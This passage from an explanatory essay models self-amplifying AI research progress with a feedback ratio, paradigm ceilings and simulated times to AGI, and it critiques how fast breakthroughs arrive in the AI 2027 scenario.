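Here *a* is how much a more capable AI could raise research productivity, *χ* is the share of that gain that reaches the next model, and *σ* is how quickly further progress gets harder. If *a* is 3, *χ* is 0.5 and *σ* is 1, *R* is 1.5. If slow code review or failed experiments lowered *χ* to 0.3, *R* would be 0.9 and improvements would die out.

The delay doesn't appear in the formula, so it doesn't affect whether progress amplifies itself, but it does limit how fast that happens. With *R* at 1.5, a small improvement can grow at most 1.5-fold in each delay. That is 2.25-fold a year if the delay is six months, and less than 1.2-fold a year if it is 30 months, as for RLVR. Faster engineering that shortened adoption could therefore make an acceleration much faster without causing it.

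Laboratories also learn from one another. Burtsev shows that an industry can pass the threshold even if no single company does. Suppose an improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.8 as much further improvement there and 0.3 as much at the other. Neither laboratory would accelerate alone, but the two together would, because *R* for the pair is 1.1. Paradigms seem to spread this way, as RLVR did within months of o1-preview. Keeping methods secret would weaken this effect.

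### When a paradigm runs out

In Burtsev's model, self-amplifying progress within a paradigm eventually stops on its own. Each paradigm has a capability ceiling, and *σ* rises without limit as capability approaches it, so *R* eventually falls below 1. A new paradigm can raise the ceiling and restart self-amplifying progress.

In his formula, *R* is proportional to the distance between capability and the paradigm's ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 1, capability has reached 0.5, and *R* has fallen to 0.75. A new paradigm that raises the ceiling to 1.5 would double the distance, so *R* would rise to 1.5. Progress could then come in bursts, one for each paradigm. If paradigms arrived sooner, the slow periods between bursts would be shorter, and a paradigm that arrived before the previous burst ended could prevent a slow period.

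Burtsev also simulates progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, which he places halfway and four-fifths of the way to a fixed ceiling on capability. Nobody has measured the strength of the feedback, so he chose values that show different kinds of behaviour. He set the no-feedback case so that AGI arrives after 24 years.

| Strength of feedback | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
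|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 |
| Too weak to amplify itself | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Just strong enough for a time | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Very strong | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In the simulation, feedback that never passes the threshold still brings superintelligence about 22 years earlier, though the simulated dates are not forecasts. A laboratory could therefore gain a great deal from automation without runaway progress.

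### The sequence in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes how automation might bring new paradigms quickly, with each one speeding up the next. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others wrote it as their best guess about the future, based on trends, war games and expert advice. It's a story about an invented company, OpenBrain, so it illustrates the argument but isn't evidence for it.

According to Knowt's study notes on the *AI 2027* scenario, a model called Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress in January 2027, and by March the company has new training methods. One is neuralese, in which a model reasons in internal numbers instead of words. Another repeatedly uses extra computing power to get better answers from a model, then trains the model to produce answers of that quality directly. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum says that by mid-2027 OpenBrain has automated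 most of its research and progress is ten times as fast. This leads to Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher.

In terms of the feedback model, the scenario assumes that faster research brings breakthroughs within months and that these breakthroughs make AI much better at research. If only the first assumption were true, progress would jump and then slow down again.

The timing also looks fast given Kokotajlo's own estimate of about an 8% chance per year of a breakthrough such as neuralese. If Agent-2 tripled that chance along with the rate of other algorithmic progress, the average wait would still be about four years. A breakthrough within a few months would require luck, an idea that was already close to working, or automation that helped breakthroughs far more than ordinary refinements.
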